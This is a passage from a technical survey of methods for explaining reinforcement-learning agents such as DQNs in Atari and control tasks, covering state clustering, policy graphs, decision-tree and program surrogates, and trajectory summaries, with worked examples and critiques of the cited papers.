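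The divers in Seaquest are a better counterexample. Only a few pixels show whether a diver is on board, yet states with a diver form separate groups. This is still not conclusive, because the agent may also move differently once it has a diver, which would change other parts of the screen.

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate meaning from appearance using Procgen, a set of games that generate levels with varied layouts and backgrounds. They added a module to a PPO agent that assigns each state to one of eight groups during training. The table compares a trained network with an untrained one. "Distance" is the average pixel distance between a state and the mean image of its group, and "switching" is the probability of moving to another group at the next step.

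| Game | Distance, untrained | Distance, trained | Switching, untrained | Switching, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | 77.1 | 100.0 | 0.283 | 0.108 |
| Jumper | 104.6 | 110.3 | 0.583 | 0.222 |
| Ninja | 87.6 | 141.5 | 0.271 | 0.268 |

States in the same group look less alike after training, so appearance alone doesn't explain the grouping. In the game Jumper, for example, the player uses a radar to look for a carrot. Erasing the carrot from one screen left the state in its original group, which suggests that the group depends on the radar.

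These results don't settle whether DQNs group states in this way. Training rewarded the module for forming compact groups, and this also affected the features the policy used. When Zhang and colleagues mapped an ordinary PPO agent with t-SNE, they found no clear groups. They therefore have good evidence that an agent can learn such groups with help, but weaker evidence that it forms them unaided.

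A direct test on a DQN could use one Seaquest recording. For each state, one would find the nearest neighbours by raw pixels, by the activations of an untrained network and by those of the trained DQN, then count how often the neighbours match the state on whether a diver is on board. If they match much more often for the trained DQN, training has made its grouping depend more on the diver. The comparison should use the activations themselves, since t-SNE could distort them.

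### From a map to a model

Describing groups by hand is slow, and two people might draw the boundaries differently. In a longer version of their paper, Zahavy and colleagues automate the work with a semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP). A Markov decision process describes a game by its states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. A SAMDP replaces the states with clusters and the actions with skills, where a skill is everything the agent does between entering one cluster and entering the next.

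The clusters depend on the features used. In one small example, an agent walks through a maze to a ball and returns along an overlapping route. Clustering by position mixes the two journeys. Zahavy and colleagues separate them by mirroring the coordinates of the return journey, and the clusters then match the skills. For a DQN, they hope that the last hidden layer already separates such states. For Atari, they cluster on each state's two t-SNE coordinates and its value estimate, all rescaled to vary equally.

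The next stage uses a version of k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest centre. To stop the agent from seeming to jump between clusters, it also considers the w states before and after each one:

c(xₜ) = argminᵢ Σ ‖xⱼ − μᵢ‖², for j from t − w to t + w

Here μᵢ is the centre of cluster i. Suppose there are centres at 0 and 10, and three consecutive states lie at 2, 6 and 1. On its own, the middle state belongs to the cluster at 10. With w = 1, the squared distances for all three states sum to 41 for the centre at 0 and 161 for the centre at 10, so the middle state joins the cluster at 0.

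Zahavy and colleagues then use the recordings to calculate the average length of each skill, the discounted reward it earns and how often the agent moves from one cluster to another. Since a skill's definition includes the cluster where it ends, they interpret these frequencies as the agent's choices among skills. This is convenient but can be misleading, because if a ghost forces the agent into a different corridor, the model counts that as a different choice.

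From these quantities, the value of each cluster follows:

v = (I − γᵏP)⁻¹ r

P contains the transition probabilities, k contains the skill lengths, r contains the rewards, and I is the identity matrix. The paper has a plus sign in place of the minus, which must be a misprint because the formula comes from rearranging v = r + γᵏPv.

Consider a model of Breakout with two clusters, one with the ball below the wall and one with the ball above it. A stay below lasts 20 decisions and earns a discounted reward of 1. Three times in four, it ends with the ball getting above the wall, and otherwise the agent loses a life. A stay above lasts 10 decisions, earns 5 and always leads back below. With γ at 0.99,

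v_below = 1 + 0.818 × 0.75 × v_above

v_above = 5 + 0.904 × v_below

The solution is about 9.1 below the wall and 13.3 above it. The plus sign would give −4.6 below the wall, although no reward in the game is negative.

### Choosing and testing a model

Zahavy and colleagues built models with 15 to 25 clusters and windows of w = 1 to 7, then compared them on four criteria, all of which should be low:

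- The value error is ‖v − v_SAMDP‖ / ‖v‖, where v contains the DQN's average value estimate for each cluster. If these averages were 9.5 and 13.0 in the Breakout example, the error would be about 3%.
- Inertia is the sum of the squared distances between the states and their cluster centres.
- The intensity factor compares the number of transitions that leave a cluster with the number that stay inside it.
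- Entropy, −Σᵢ |Cᵢ| Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ, is low when each cluster nearly always leads to the same next one. |Cᵢ| is the number of states in cluster i.

They ranked the models on each of four criteria and took the same number of top models from each ranking, increasing that number until one model appeared in all four.

In Breakout, the chosen model recovered most of the groups the researchers had found by hand. It also scored at least as well as all 10,000 models they built from random clusters. This is a weak test, because random clusters ignore both similarity and time, so the agent would appear to switch between them constantly. Applying the whole procedure to an untrained network's activations would be a harder test.

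The model's values were also close to the DQN's, which supports the model, although the two are defined slightly differently. The equation gives the value on entering a cluster, while the DQN's figure is an average over the states in it. If the value climbs steadily within a cluster, as it does during tunnelling, the two should differ even if the model is perfect.

Another test compared how often the agent's choices matched the model's recommendations with how well it scored. For most clusters, the agent earned more in games where it more often chose the skill with the highest predicted value. In recordings not used to compute the recommendations, the agent's choices also matched them more closely in its best games than in its worst.

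### The eject experiment

Zahavy and colleagues then used the model to decide when a DQN should hand over control. They built it from 100 training trajectories, estimating transition probabilities T⁺ from the trajectories with the highest rewards and T⁻ from those with the lowest. They tracked the agent's moves between clusters in each of 60 test trajectories and "ejected" it once those moves were more likely under T⁻ than under T⁺.

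Suppose one cluster leads to B with probability 0.8 in good games and 0.5 in bad ones, and otherwise leads to C. If the agent first goes to B, its path is more likely in good games (0.8 versus 0.5), so it continues. If it later returns to the same cluster and goes to C, its whole path is now less likely in good games (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16) than in bad ones (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), so it hands over control.

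The trajectories that were never ejected earned a higher average reward than the full set of 60, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pac-Man. Ejecting a trajectory means handing over control when the model predicts it will go badly, but no person or other agent took over in the experiment. The gains come from leaving the ejected trajectories out of the average, and the DQN did not play any better. If a third of the Breakout trajectories had been ejected, a 36% gain would mean that they earned only 28% of the overall average.

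The experiment is still evidence that moves between clusters can help predict a poor result. The warning's practical value depends on how early it comes and how well the replacement plays. It would also be worth comparing the model with a simpler alarm, such as one that ejects the agent when its highest Q-value falls below a threshold.

### Losing the Markov property

A SAMDP predicts the next cluster from the current one alone. This is correct only if the clusters have the Markov property, meaning that once the current cluster is known, the agent's earlier path adds no information about the next one. Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters may not have this property.

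The model fails on the walk to the ball and back. Suppose the clusters are the start, the middle of the maze and the ball, and both journeys pass through the same middle cluster. Half of the exits from the middle lead to the ball and half lead to the start. The model has these transition frequencies right, but it predicts that an agent coming from the start will turn back half the time, which the real agent never does.

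The DQN's choice depends only on its current input, so this apparent dependence on history comes from merging states that differ. The problem is smaller when transitions between clusters have low entropy, because if a cluster always leads to the same next cluster, knowing the earlier path can't improve the prediction. One can measure the problem by testing on new recordings whether knowing the previous cluster as well as the current one improves predictions of the next.

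### Abstract policy graphs

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) defines each group of states exactly instead of by its position on a map. Building the paper's abstract policy graph requires a policy, its value function and recorded transitions, with every state described by yes-or-no features. The algorithm can use data from earlier in training because it discards transitions in which the recorded action differs from the current policy's.

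It first groups states by the agent's action, then keeps splitting the groups by the feature that matters most to the value. The importance of a feature within a group is

I = (q₀ − q₁) √(p₀ p₁)

where q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are their shares of the group. If a quarter of the states have the feature and an average value of 10, while the rest average 6, then I = −4 × 0.433 = −1.73. Splitting stops when no importance exceeds a threshold in size. The features used for the splits define each group, and the recorded transitions supply the probabilities of moving between groups.

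Topin and Veloso tested this method in PrereqWorld, a task in which an agent must make some items before it can make others. They calculated the policies by value iteration, so these results do not cover DQNs. In versions with 15 features, the method identified which features mattered with over 93% accuracy when it had transitions from only 10% of the states. Its predictions of future actions were consistently right when the task had no randomness. With randomness, they gradually became less accurate for actions further ahead, as expected if the Markov assumption is only approximate. The graphs stayed small even as the number of states grew from 32 to more than a billion.

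A DQN would be harder to summarise. Milani and colleagues note that the method assumes binary features, which someone would have to define for an Atari screen. In PrereqWorld, the value also counts the expected number of steps left, so states with the same action and value are often interchangeable. In an Atari game, such states can lead to quite different events.

The threshold is another problem. Topin and Veloso set it to the smallest action gap, which is 1 in PrereqWorld. A DQN's smallest gap is probably close to zero, so the same rule would keep splitting states until the graph was too large to read. A higher threshold would keep the graph small but would merge states whose values differ by more than the action gap.

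### CAPS

*CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) produces policy graphs with labels in plain English. The method records up to 500 steps of play and clusters the states together with the agent's actions and values. Its clustering algorithm, CLTree, scatters artificial points evenly among the real ones and trains a decision tree to tell the two apart. The tree's leaves then mark regions where real states are common. Cutting the tree at a greater depth gives a larger graph.

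CAPS chooses the depth by adding a value error, the average entropy of the actions within each cluster, and a penalty for the number of clusters. As printed, the value error compares a cluster's value with the discounted value of the clusters that follow but leaves out the reward earned on the way, so even a perfect graph would have an error wherever rewards are not zero.

A user supplies simple descriptions for the labels, such as "on the left slope" or "moving right slowly". CAPS includes a description in a cluster's label if it is true of a large enough share of the cluster's states. It joins strongly correlated descriptions with "and", and others with "or". Labelling comes after clustering, so a poor label can't change the actions that the graph predicts. Labels can still be very vague. For example, one label for CartPole describes a standing pole and a cart that is moving left or right,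 on the left or in the middle.

McCalmon and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of the agent's actions that match the graph's prediction, in five small tasks and found it similar for DQN and PPO agents. On PPO agents, CAPS did about as well as the two older kinds of graph or better, except in a gridworld, where Topin and Veloso's method could almost memorise the policy.

Zahavy and colleagues' original Atari method used hand-made features only to colour the map, and its SAMDP clustered states by their t-SNE coordinates and values. In *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) blame the lower fidelity of Zahavy and colleagues' graphs on clustering by hand-made features, but that criticism doesn't fit the original method.

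McCalmon and colleagues also recruited 120 people online to interpret an agent in Mountain Car. Participants saw one frame of the game, chose the matching group in a graph, and predicted the agent's next action after learning which group was correct. These are the results for all responses:

| Graph | Responses | Correct group | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
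| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The figures in the paper's abstract, 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best graph, cover only the 20 slowest responses for each method. CAPS still has a large advantage when all responses are included, but much of it may come from the labels, which only the CAPS graph had. Adding the same labels to the other graphs would show whether CAPS also groups the states better.

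Without a graph, only 3% of the predictions were correct, although guessing among three actions would give about 33%. The frames evidently showed moments when the agent's best move was counterintuitive, so a graph could help less in ordinary states.

Liu and colleagues extend CAPS to answer "what if" questions. For a DQN, they use state importance to find the clusters where the choice of action seems to matter most. They force the agent to take a different action in those clusters, let it continue, and report how long it takes to finish and how likely it is to fail. After asking three such questions, at least 68.2% of users were more confident that they understood the agent, though this doesn't show that their understanding improved.

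## Replacing the network with a decision tree or program

A surrogate is a simpler model trained to imitate the network. Unlike a policy graph, which describes how an agent behaves in groups of states, a surrogate gives an action for every state, so it can also play the game by itself. The usual choice is a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle. Each path through the tests ends at a leaf that specifies an action.

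### Learning from the agent's own play

The simplest method is to let the DQN play, record each state with the action it chose, and train a decision tree to predict the action from the state. SILVER and ReShap also fit their surrogates to recorded play. A tree trained this way can agree with the DQN in nearly every recorded state and still play badly, because its own mistakes take it to states that the DQN never visited.

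Suppose the tree errs in one in 1,000 of the DQN's states, and a game lasts 100 decisions. If the tree recovered at once from every mistake, it would make 0.1 mistakes per game on average. If its first mistake led to unfamiliar states where every later choice was also wrong, the average would be about 4.9. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the worst case:

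J(imitator) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

Here J is the total cost of a game in which each step costs at most 1, T is the number of steps, and ε is the imitator's error rate in the teacher's states.

Their teachers were a person and a planning program, not DQNs. In a kart-racing game, recording more of the person's laps did not improve the imitator, because the laps were so alike that they rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the imitator often got stuck when it stood right against one.

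The remedy of Ross and colleagues is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation):

1. Let the teacher play, and train an imitator on its states and actions.
2. Let the imitator play, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new imitator on everything, and return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the imitator that does best in a separate test.

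After 15 rounds, the kart stopped falling off the track. In theory, the performance loss grows with uTε instead of T²ε, where u is the largest loss a single wrong action can cause and ε is the error rate on the states collected over all rounds.

A DQN is a convenient teacher for a decision tree because it can label any number of states with actions. Its choices may be poor in states far from those it reaches in its own play, and the tree will copy them. This is a drawback if the goal is a tree that plays well, but a tree meant to explain the DQN should include its bad moves.

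### VIPER

The cost u can be as large as the whole remaining reward. In CartPole, one wrong push at a critical moment lets the pole fall, while most pushes hardly matter. DAgger counts every disagreement equally. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which uses the teacher's Q-values to make the tree most accurate where a mistake could be expensive. It weights each state by its state importance:

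w(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

VIPER adds one step to the DAgger loop. In each round, it samples states from all the data collected so far, in proportion to their weights, and then fits the tree to that sample.

The paddle state described earlier, in which the DQN moves left, has a weight of 2.5. VIPER draws it 25 times as often as a state with a weight of 0.1. Suppose a small tree has to put this state in the same leaf as ten states with a weight of 0.1, in which the DQN stays still:

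| | Left | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 1 | 10 |
| Total weight | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Without weights, the leaf's action would be "stay", which disagrees with the DQN in one of the 11 states. VIPER's weights change the action to "left", which disagrees in the other ten, because mistakes in those ten unimportant states can lose at most 1.0 in total, while one mistake in the paddle state can lose up to 2.5.

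The weight measures the worst possible mistake, though, and the tree may make a smaller one. Staying still in the paddle state lowers the expected return by only the action gap of 0.6, so the weighting could lead to the worse leaf here. Training the tree on the loss in expected return for each action would avoid this.

### Tree sizes in Pong and CartPole

Bastani and colleagues used a DQN as the teacher in only one of their tasks, Atari Pong. The DQN played from the screen and won every point, for a score of 21. The tree instead received the ball's position and velocity, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the player's paddle. After 80 rounds of ten games each, VIPER produced a 769-node tree (counting both questions and leaves) that also scored 21.

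DAgger needed far larger trees to reach the same scores:

| Score in Atari Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as many points won as lost) | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Most of the VIPER tree serves to win the last point: 127 nodes were enough for a score of 20.

Bastani and colleagues think the weighting probably explains the difference in size, but its benefit may vary by task. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) tried VIPER with and without the weighting on four other tasks, using policy-gradient teachers. The best settings for two of the tasks omitted the weighting. Such teachers have no Q-values, so VIPER uses the logarithms of their action probabilities instead, which may make less useful weights.

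The teachers for CartPole and a simplified Pong were also policy-gradient networks. In CartPole, a tree with three nodes (one question and two possible actions) kept the pole up for the full 200 steps. In Pong, a tree with 31 nodes lasted the full 250 steps.

### What the proofs cover

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because they are easy to verify. Formal verification proves that a property holds for every state in some range, including states nobody has tested. A tree suits this because each leaf assigns one action to a box-shaped region of states.

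In the simplified Pong, a ball bounces between three walls and a paddle. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. They combined the tree and the equations of motion into one logical formula and used a program called Z3 to look for a violation. Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. They repaired the tree by adding one question at the top that leads to a safer action in such states. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses, provided the ball's vertical speed is above a set minimum.

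The other proofs are more limited. For CartPole, the proof that the pole stays up covers only the first ten steps and relies on a linear approximation of the physics. Neither the tree nor the network was stable in the engineering sense of settling at the upright position, so Bastani and colleagues trained a separate tree to imitate a classical controller and proved that this tree was stable near the upright position.

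"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" had no equations of motion for Atari Pong, so it could not prove that its decision tree never loses. Instead, it calculated the tree's robustness, which is how far all the input features can shift before the action changes. At five randomly chosen states, the robustness ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each calculation took less than three seconds. When a verifier called Reluplex did the same calculation for a policy-gradient network, it took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of the states and had not finished after an hour at the fifth.

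All of these guarantees concern the trees. None of them covers the DQN.

### Trees that imitate Q-values

A tree that copies only the chosen action discards the Q-values of the alternatives. Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, kept them by building one tree for each action. Each leaf contains a linear formula that predicts the DQN's Q-value for that action:

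Q(s, a) ≈ w · s + b

While the DQN plays, the algorithm passes every state down to a leaf and adjusts that leaf's weights to bring its prediction closer to the DQN's Q-value. When further adjustment no longer improves the predictions much, the algorithm splits the leaf in two, using the test that leaves the least variation in Q-values on each side.

The table compares these trees with DQNs in three games. M5 is an older algorithm that also builds trees with linear formulas in the leaves. For this comparison, both kinds of tree learned from recordings of the DQN's entire training.

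| | Average error, Mountain Car Q-values | Return, Mountain Car | Return, CartPole | Return, Flappy Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | – | −126.4 | 175.5 | 123.4 |
| Linear model U-tree | 0.467 | −154.6 | 145.8 | 97.6 |
| M5 | 0.183 | −178.7 | 50.0 | 78.3 |

In Mountain Car and Flappy Bird, M5 predicted the Q-values more accurately than the U-tree but played worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, which contain many poor moves from early in training. M5 fits all of them equally, while the U-tree fits the most recent ones more closely. When the U-trees learned from the finished DQN's play instead, their returns improved slightly in all three games.

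Small action gaps probably contribute too. In the paddle state, the DQN's values are 4.6 for left and 4.0 for stay. A tree that predicted 4.2 for left and 4.3 for stay would be within 9% of both values but would choose stay instead of left. A low average error in the Q-values is therefore weak evidence that a tree reproduces the policy.

The rules that Liu and colleagues extracted for Mountain Car are easy to follow. When the car has almost stopped on the left slope, pushing right has the highest Q-value. When it is climbing that slope fast, pushing left is better, because the extra height gives it more energy for the run to the right. In Flappy Bird, where the trees split on individual pixels, the rules are much harder to read.

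### A program for Pong

A program can state a smooth rule such as "move in proportion to the distance from the ball" in one line, whereas a tree can only approximate it with many steps. In *Explaining Transition Systems through Program Induction*, Penkov and Ramamoorthy (2017) searched for a short program that reproduces how a DQN moves its paddle in Pong when the ball is on the right side of the screen. They recorded a single game and used a hand-made detector to extract the positions of the ball and both paddles.

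The search begins with an empty program and repeatedly replaces one number or variable with a small calculation. It picks the one to which the program's error is most sensitive, then tunes the constants by gradient descent. Each program's score adds its error to a penalty for complexity:

penalty = 10 × depth + 5 × number of constants + number of variables

The search continues from the program with the lowest score. After 38 rounds, it settled on a rule of the form

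move = k₁ × (ball position) − k₂ × (paddle position)

with k₂ slightly larger than k₁. If the two were equal, this would be a proportional controller, which moves the paddle towards the ball at a speed proportional to the distance between them. The second-best program was a controller of this kind.

Penkov and Ramamoorthy interpret the larger k₂ as damping, which steadies the paddle's motion, and conclude that the DQN learned the dynamics of controlling the paddle. That reading is doubtful because damping opposes speed, and neither term contains a speed. Unequal constants shift the point where the paddle comes to rest. If k₁ were 1 and k₂ were 1.1, a ball at position 110 would bring the paddle to rest at 100.

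The search also had little chance of finding anything else, because it could add, subtract and scale the positions but had no velocities or if-then rules. It therefore could not express "move to where the ball will land". The program scored 11.1 over 100 games, and an optimised DQN scored 18.9. Penkov and Ramamoorthy attribute the shortfall to information that their detector does not capture. The DQN may also score higher because it anticipates the ball's path. One could test this by showing the DQN a ball that is level with the paddle but rising steeply. A proportional controller would stay where it is, whereas a player that anticipates would move up.

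### A surrogate for Rainbow

In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) fitted decision trees to Rainbow agents in 13 Atari games without a hand-made object detector for each game. Their program treats the most common colour on the screen as background and every connected patch of another colour as an object. The tree takes the objects' positions and velocities as input.

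They trained each tree on 25 games that began with 0 to 24 idle steps, then tested how often it matched the agent in five games that began with 25 to 29 idle steps. In a second version, the game randomly repeated the previous action a quarter of the time. The last column shows results from a separate test, described below.

| Game | Agreement | Agreement with random repeats | Agent changed its action after a swap |
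|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 98.2% | 96.3% | 92.5% |
| Seaquest | 99.0% | 72.6% | 76.8% |
| Space Invaders | 99.5% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| Boxing | 58.0% | 76.2% | 86.0% |

Without the random repeats, Atari games are predictable, so a test game that starts one idle step later may go much like a training game. The near-perfect agreement in Seaquest and Space Invaders seems to have depended on this similarity. Boxing does not fit the pattern. Its animated figures break the assumption that an object keeps one shape, and Sieusahai and Guzdial suggest that the features also omit objects' relative positions.

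The evaluation measured the trees' agreement with the agent but not their game scores. The trees learned only from the agent's own play, so even 98% agreement does not show that a tree could play Breakout.

Sieusahai and Guzdial also tested whether the surrogate relied on the same objects as the agent. They used Shapley values to find the objects that most affected the surrogate's prediction, swapped those objects' features with values from other states, and kept the swap that changed the prediction most. On average, the Rainbow agent then changed its action in 72% of cases. The surrogate in this test was an ensemble of 100 trees, which is too many for a person to read as a policy.

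A figure of 72% is hard to interpret without a control, because when action gaps are small, almost any visible change to the screen might alter the action. If swapping randomly chosen objects changed the action in 65% of cases, the surrogate would have identified very little. If random swaps changed it in only 20% of cases, the 72% would be strong evidence that the agent also uses the objects the surrogate uses.

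### Rules in logic

A more recent approach writes the surrogate as logical rules. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a DQN that drives a car across a road junction by speeding up, slowing down or keeping its speed. People first define simple statements about the scene, such as "another vehicle is in the same lane" or "another vehicle is closer than a certain distance". A program called ILASP then looks for the shortest set of rules that derives the agent's action, and no other action, from the statements true in each recorded state.

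In the rules for the trained DQN, the car's speed depends mainly on its distance from other vehicles crossing the junction. The car speeds up only when no other vehicle is in the way.

Veronese and colleagues propose several measures for such rules. The activation rate is how often the rules derive an action when the agent takes it. They calculate it separately for each action because a set of rules can be accurate for braking but poor for accelerating. Other measures cover how much each statement contributes to the rules and how much two sets of rules differ, such as sets from two points in training.

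The activation rate does not count states where the rules derive an action the agent doesn't take. Suppose the agent speeds up in 40 of 100 states, and the rules derive "speed up" in 36 of those and in 30 others. The activation rate is 36/40, or 90%, but only 36 of the 66 "speed up" derivations are correct, or 55%. A rule that always derived "speed up" would have an activation rate of 100%. Reporting both percentages would show both kinds of error.

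### How large is too large to read?

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always list the questions that led a VIPER tree to an action, but a person cannot work through a deep tree by hand. A tree can therefore be easy to follow for one decision but too large to understand as a whole. The 769-node Pong tree has 385 leaves. If its branches were equally long, a reader could follow any single decision in about nine questions, but would have to understand 385 routes to know the policy.

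For a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues needed even more nodes, 9,757, to come close to the return of a PPO network.

Node counts are not comparable across types of surrogate either, because a leaf in a VIPER tree contains one action, while a leaf in a linear model U-tree has a weight for every input. Liu and colleagues count 6,400 inputs in Flappy Bird, so a linear model U-tree with 220 leaves could contain about 1.4 million weights, nearly as many as a standard DQN.

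### From imitation to explanation

Even if a small tree always chose the DQN's action in recorded play, that would not show that the DQN follows the tree's rules. VIPER produced a 769-node tree and DAgger a 7,967-node tree from the same Pong DQN, and both trees win every point. At most one of them could describe how the network decides, and many other trees may play equally well.

The missed ball in the simplified Pong is another example. Bastani and colleagues checked the original network and found that it did not have this fault, although they could not rule out others. Someone who used the tree to explain the network would have wrongly concluded that the network also misses the ball.

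Equal scores are even weaker evidence of a faithful copy than agreement is. Bastani and colleagues construct a game in which one policy matches the teacher in all but one state and earns nothing, while another differs from it in nearly every state and earns almost the full reward. The second policy would be a very poor description of the teacher despite its higher score.

As with Shapley values, hand-chosen inputs can hide what the network responds to. The VIPER tree for Pong has no input for the opponent's paddle, so it can't show that the DQN responds to it. In the driving study, the DQN receives the speed and heading of other vehicles, but the rules are built from statements about positions only. The rules therefore can't distinguish a parked car from one approaching at the same distance, even if the DQN does.

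A surrogate is still a good source of testable predictions because its conditions have exact thresholds. If a tree moves the paddle up once the ball is more than three pixels above it, one can place the ball two and then four pixels above the paddle and check whether the DQN's action also changes. States where two equally good surrogates choose different actions are especially useful, since at least one of the surrogates must be wrong about what the DQN does there.

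### Using the tree instead of the network

Bastani and colleagues avoid the problem of faithfulness by using the tree instead of the network to play. The proofs then apply to the system in use, and the tree is an exact account of its own decisions, so it no longer matters whether the DQN worked the same way. People can also repair a tree directly, as they did in the simplified Pong by adding one question.

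This is a strong reply when the goal is a safe controller and the tree plays as well as the network. Often the replacement plays worse, and the linear model U-trees and the Pong program all scored below their DQNs. A proof also depends on accurate equations of motion, which nobody had for Atari Pong. And a tree that takes positions and speeds as inputs needs a detector to extract them from the screen. If the detector mistakes part of the score display for the ball, the verified tree will follow the wrong object even though the proof is correct.

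## Showing and tracing trajectories

A trajectory is a recording of the DQN's own play that lists the states, actions and rewards in order. It shows exactly what the DQN did, whereas a surrogate can be wrong about what the DQN does in a given state, and it doesn't require anyone to choose features. At 15 decisions a second, an hour of play contains 54,000 decisions, which makes long recordings hard to review. An interpreter can select a few clips to show a person, or start from a result and trace it back to its causes.

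### HIGHLIGHTS

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, describe an algorithm that chooses the clips. It runs the trained agent through a number of simulated games and computes the state importance (the highest Q-value minus the lowest) at every step:

1. While the summary has fewer than k clips, add a clip around the current state.
2. Once the summary is full, compare the current state's importance with the lowest in the summary. If the current one is higher, replace that clip.
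3. After adding a clip, wait a fixed number of steps before considering another state, so that clips don't overlap.

Amir and Amir used five clips from 50 games, with a wait of 50 steps. Each 40-state clip showed the important state, the 29 before it and the ten after it. The agents played Ms. Pac-Man, but they were not DQNs. Their Q-values were weighted sums of seven hand-made features, and they chose from at most four moves. The method takes little more computation than running the games.

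Important states often resemble one another, so a summary can end up with five versions of the same escape. The variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV finds the clip in the summary that is most similar to the current state and replaces it only if the current state is more important. This requires a measure of distance between states. Suppose the summary has room for two clips, and the agent meets these five states, far enough apart for the algorithm to consider each one:

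| State | Situation | Importance | HIGHLIGHTS keeps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power pellet nearby | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Ghost close behind | 2.5 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | Empty corridor | 0.4 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | Ghost close behind | 2.9 | 2, 4 | 1, 4 |
| 5 | Power pellet nearby | 1.8 | 2, 4 | 4, 5 |

HIGHLIGHTS ends with two ghost clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares state 4 with the other ghost state and state 5 with the other pellet state, so it ends with one ghost clip and one pellet clip. But its result depends on the order of the states. If the two ghost states had come first, they would have filled the summary, and neither pellet state would have been important enough to replace one of them.

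The waiting period has a similar side effect. If a ghost closes in over 20 steps and the importance rises from 1.3 to 3.0, the algorithm may add the state at 1.3 and then skip the peak, which lies outside the clip. Amir and Amir note that the algorithm is easy to adapt to finished recordings. If the Q-values were saved, one can choose the peaks afterwards.

### Other reasons to show a moment

State importance can be high because of a single bad move that the agent would never make. In 2018, Huang and colleagues proposed a different criterion based on critical states, which *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes as those in which one action is worth much more than the others. One way to measure this is to subtract the average Q-value from the highest. In the paddle example, with Q-values of 4.6, 4.0, 3.9 and 2.1, the difference is 0.95. If the three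 rejected actions were all worth 2.1, the difference would rise to 1.88, but the state importance would not change.

In *Interestingness Elements*, Sequeira and Gervasio add criteria that don't depend on differences in value. One selects sequences of relevant states instead of single moments. Their visual summaries build on HIGHLIGHTS, and the added criteria let them cover more than the highest-stakes moments. The drawback is that someone has to decide how many clips to include for each criterion.

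*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) compares two agents using clips of their disagreements. Amitai and Amir point out that two agents are likely to find the same states important, such as those in which they must evade danger. If both act sensibly there, their HIGHLIGHTS summaries look alike, even if one agent is much better overall.

To compare two DQNs, one can let the first play and compute the second's choice in every state. Many disagreements will be trivial because action gaps are so small, so they need to be ranked by the difference in Q-value. If the first DQN values left at 4.6 and stay at 4.0, and the second would stay, then staying is worse by 0.6 according to the first DQN's estimates. The second DQN's Q-values may give a different figure, and playing on from that state with each agent in turn would show which estimate is closer. Repeating the comparison with the second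 DQN in control is also useful, because the two agents may reach different parts of the game.

### What a summary leaves out

HIGHLIGHTS inherits the errors in the Q-values and tends to select states where those errors are largest. In the earlier illustration of estimation error, states with four equally good actions have an average importance of 1.2. About one in 70 of these states has an importance above 1.9, so a search for the highest values over 50 games would find many of them, and the summary would show moments when the choice of action didn't matter.

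The summary can also omit states that matter, which is a worse error for someone looking for faults. If a DQN doesn't recognise a ghost around the corner as a threat, it gives all its moves similar values, so the state's importance is low and the summary leaves out the blunder. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may fail to recognise the states that people consider important, and suggest combining the importance values of several agents. Importance is also low once ghosts have trapped the player on both sides, because no move can help. A death therefore appears in the summary only if it follows an important state closely enough to fall within the same clip.

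Important moments are also unrepresentative of ordinary play. A viewer who sees five clips of narrow escapes can't tell whether such escapes happen ten times a game or five times in 50 games. Amir and Amir recommend showing how likely the agent is to encounter each state. One could do this by grouping the states, as a SAMDP does, and labelling each clip with its group's share of play.

Methods that select clips can only show situations the agent has already met. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Counterfactual Trajectories* addresses this by guiding the agent to more varied, unfamiliar states and showing what it does from there. The new clips show what the agent can do wrong, but how much those mistakes matter depends on whether the agent will reach such states once deployed.

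### Decisive steps and formative experience

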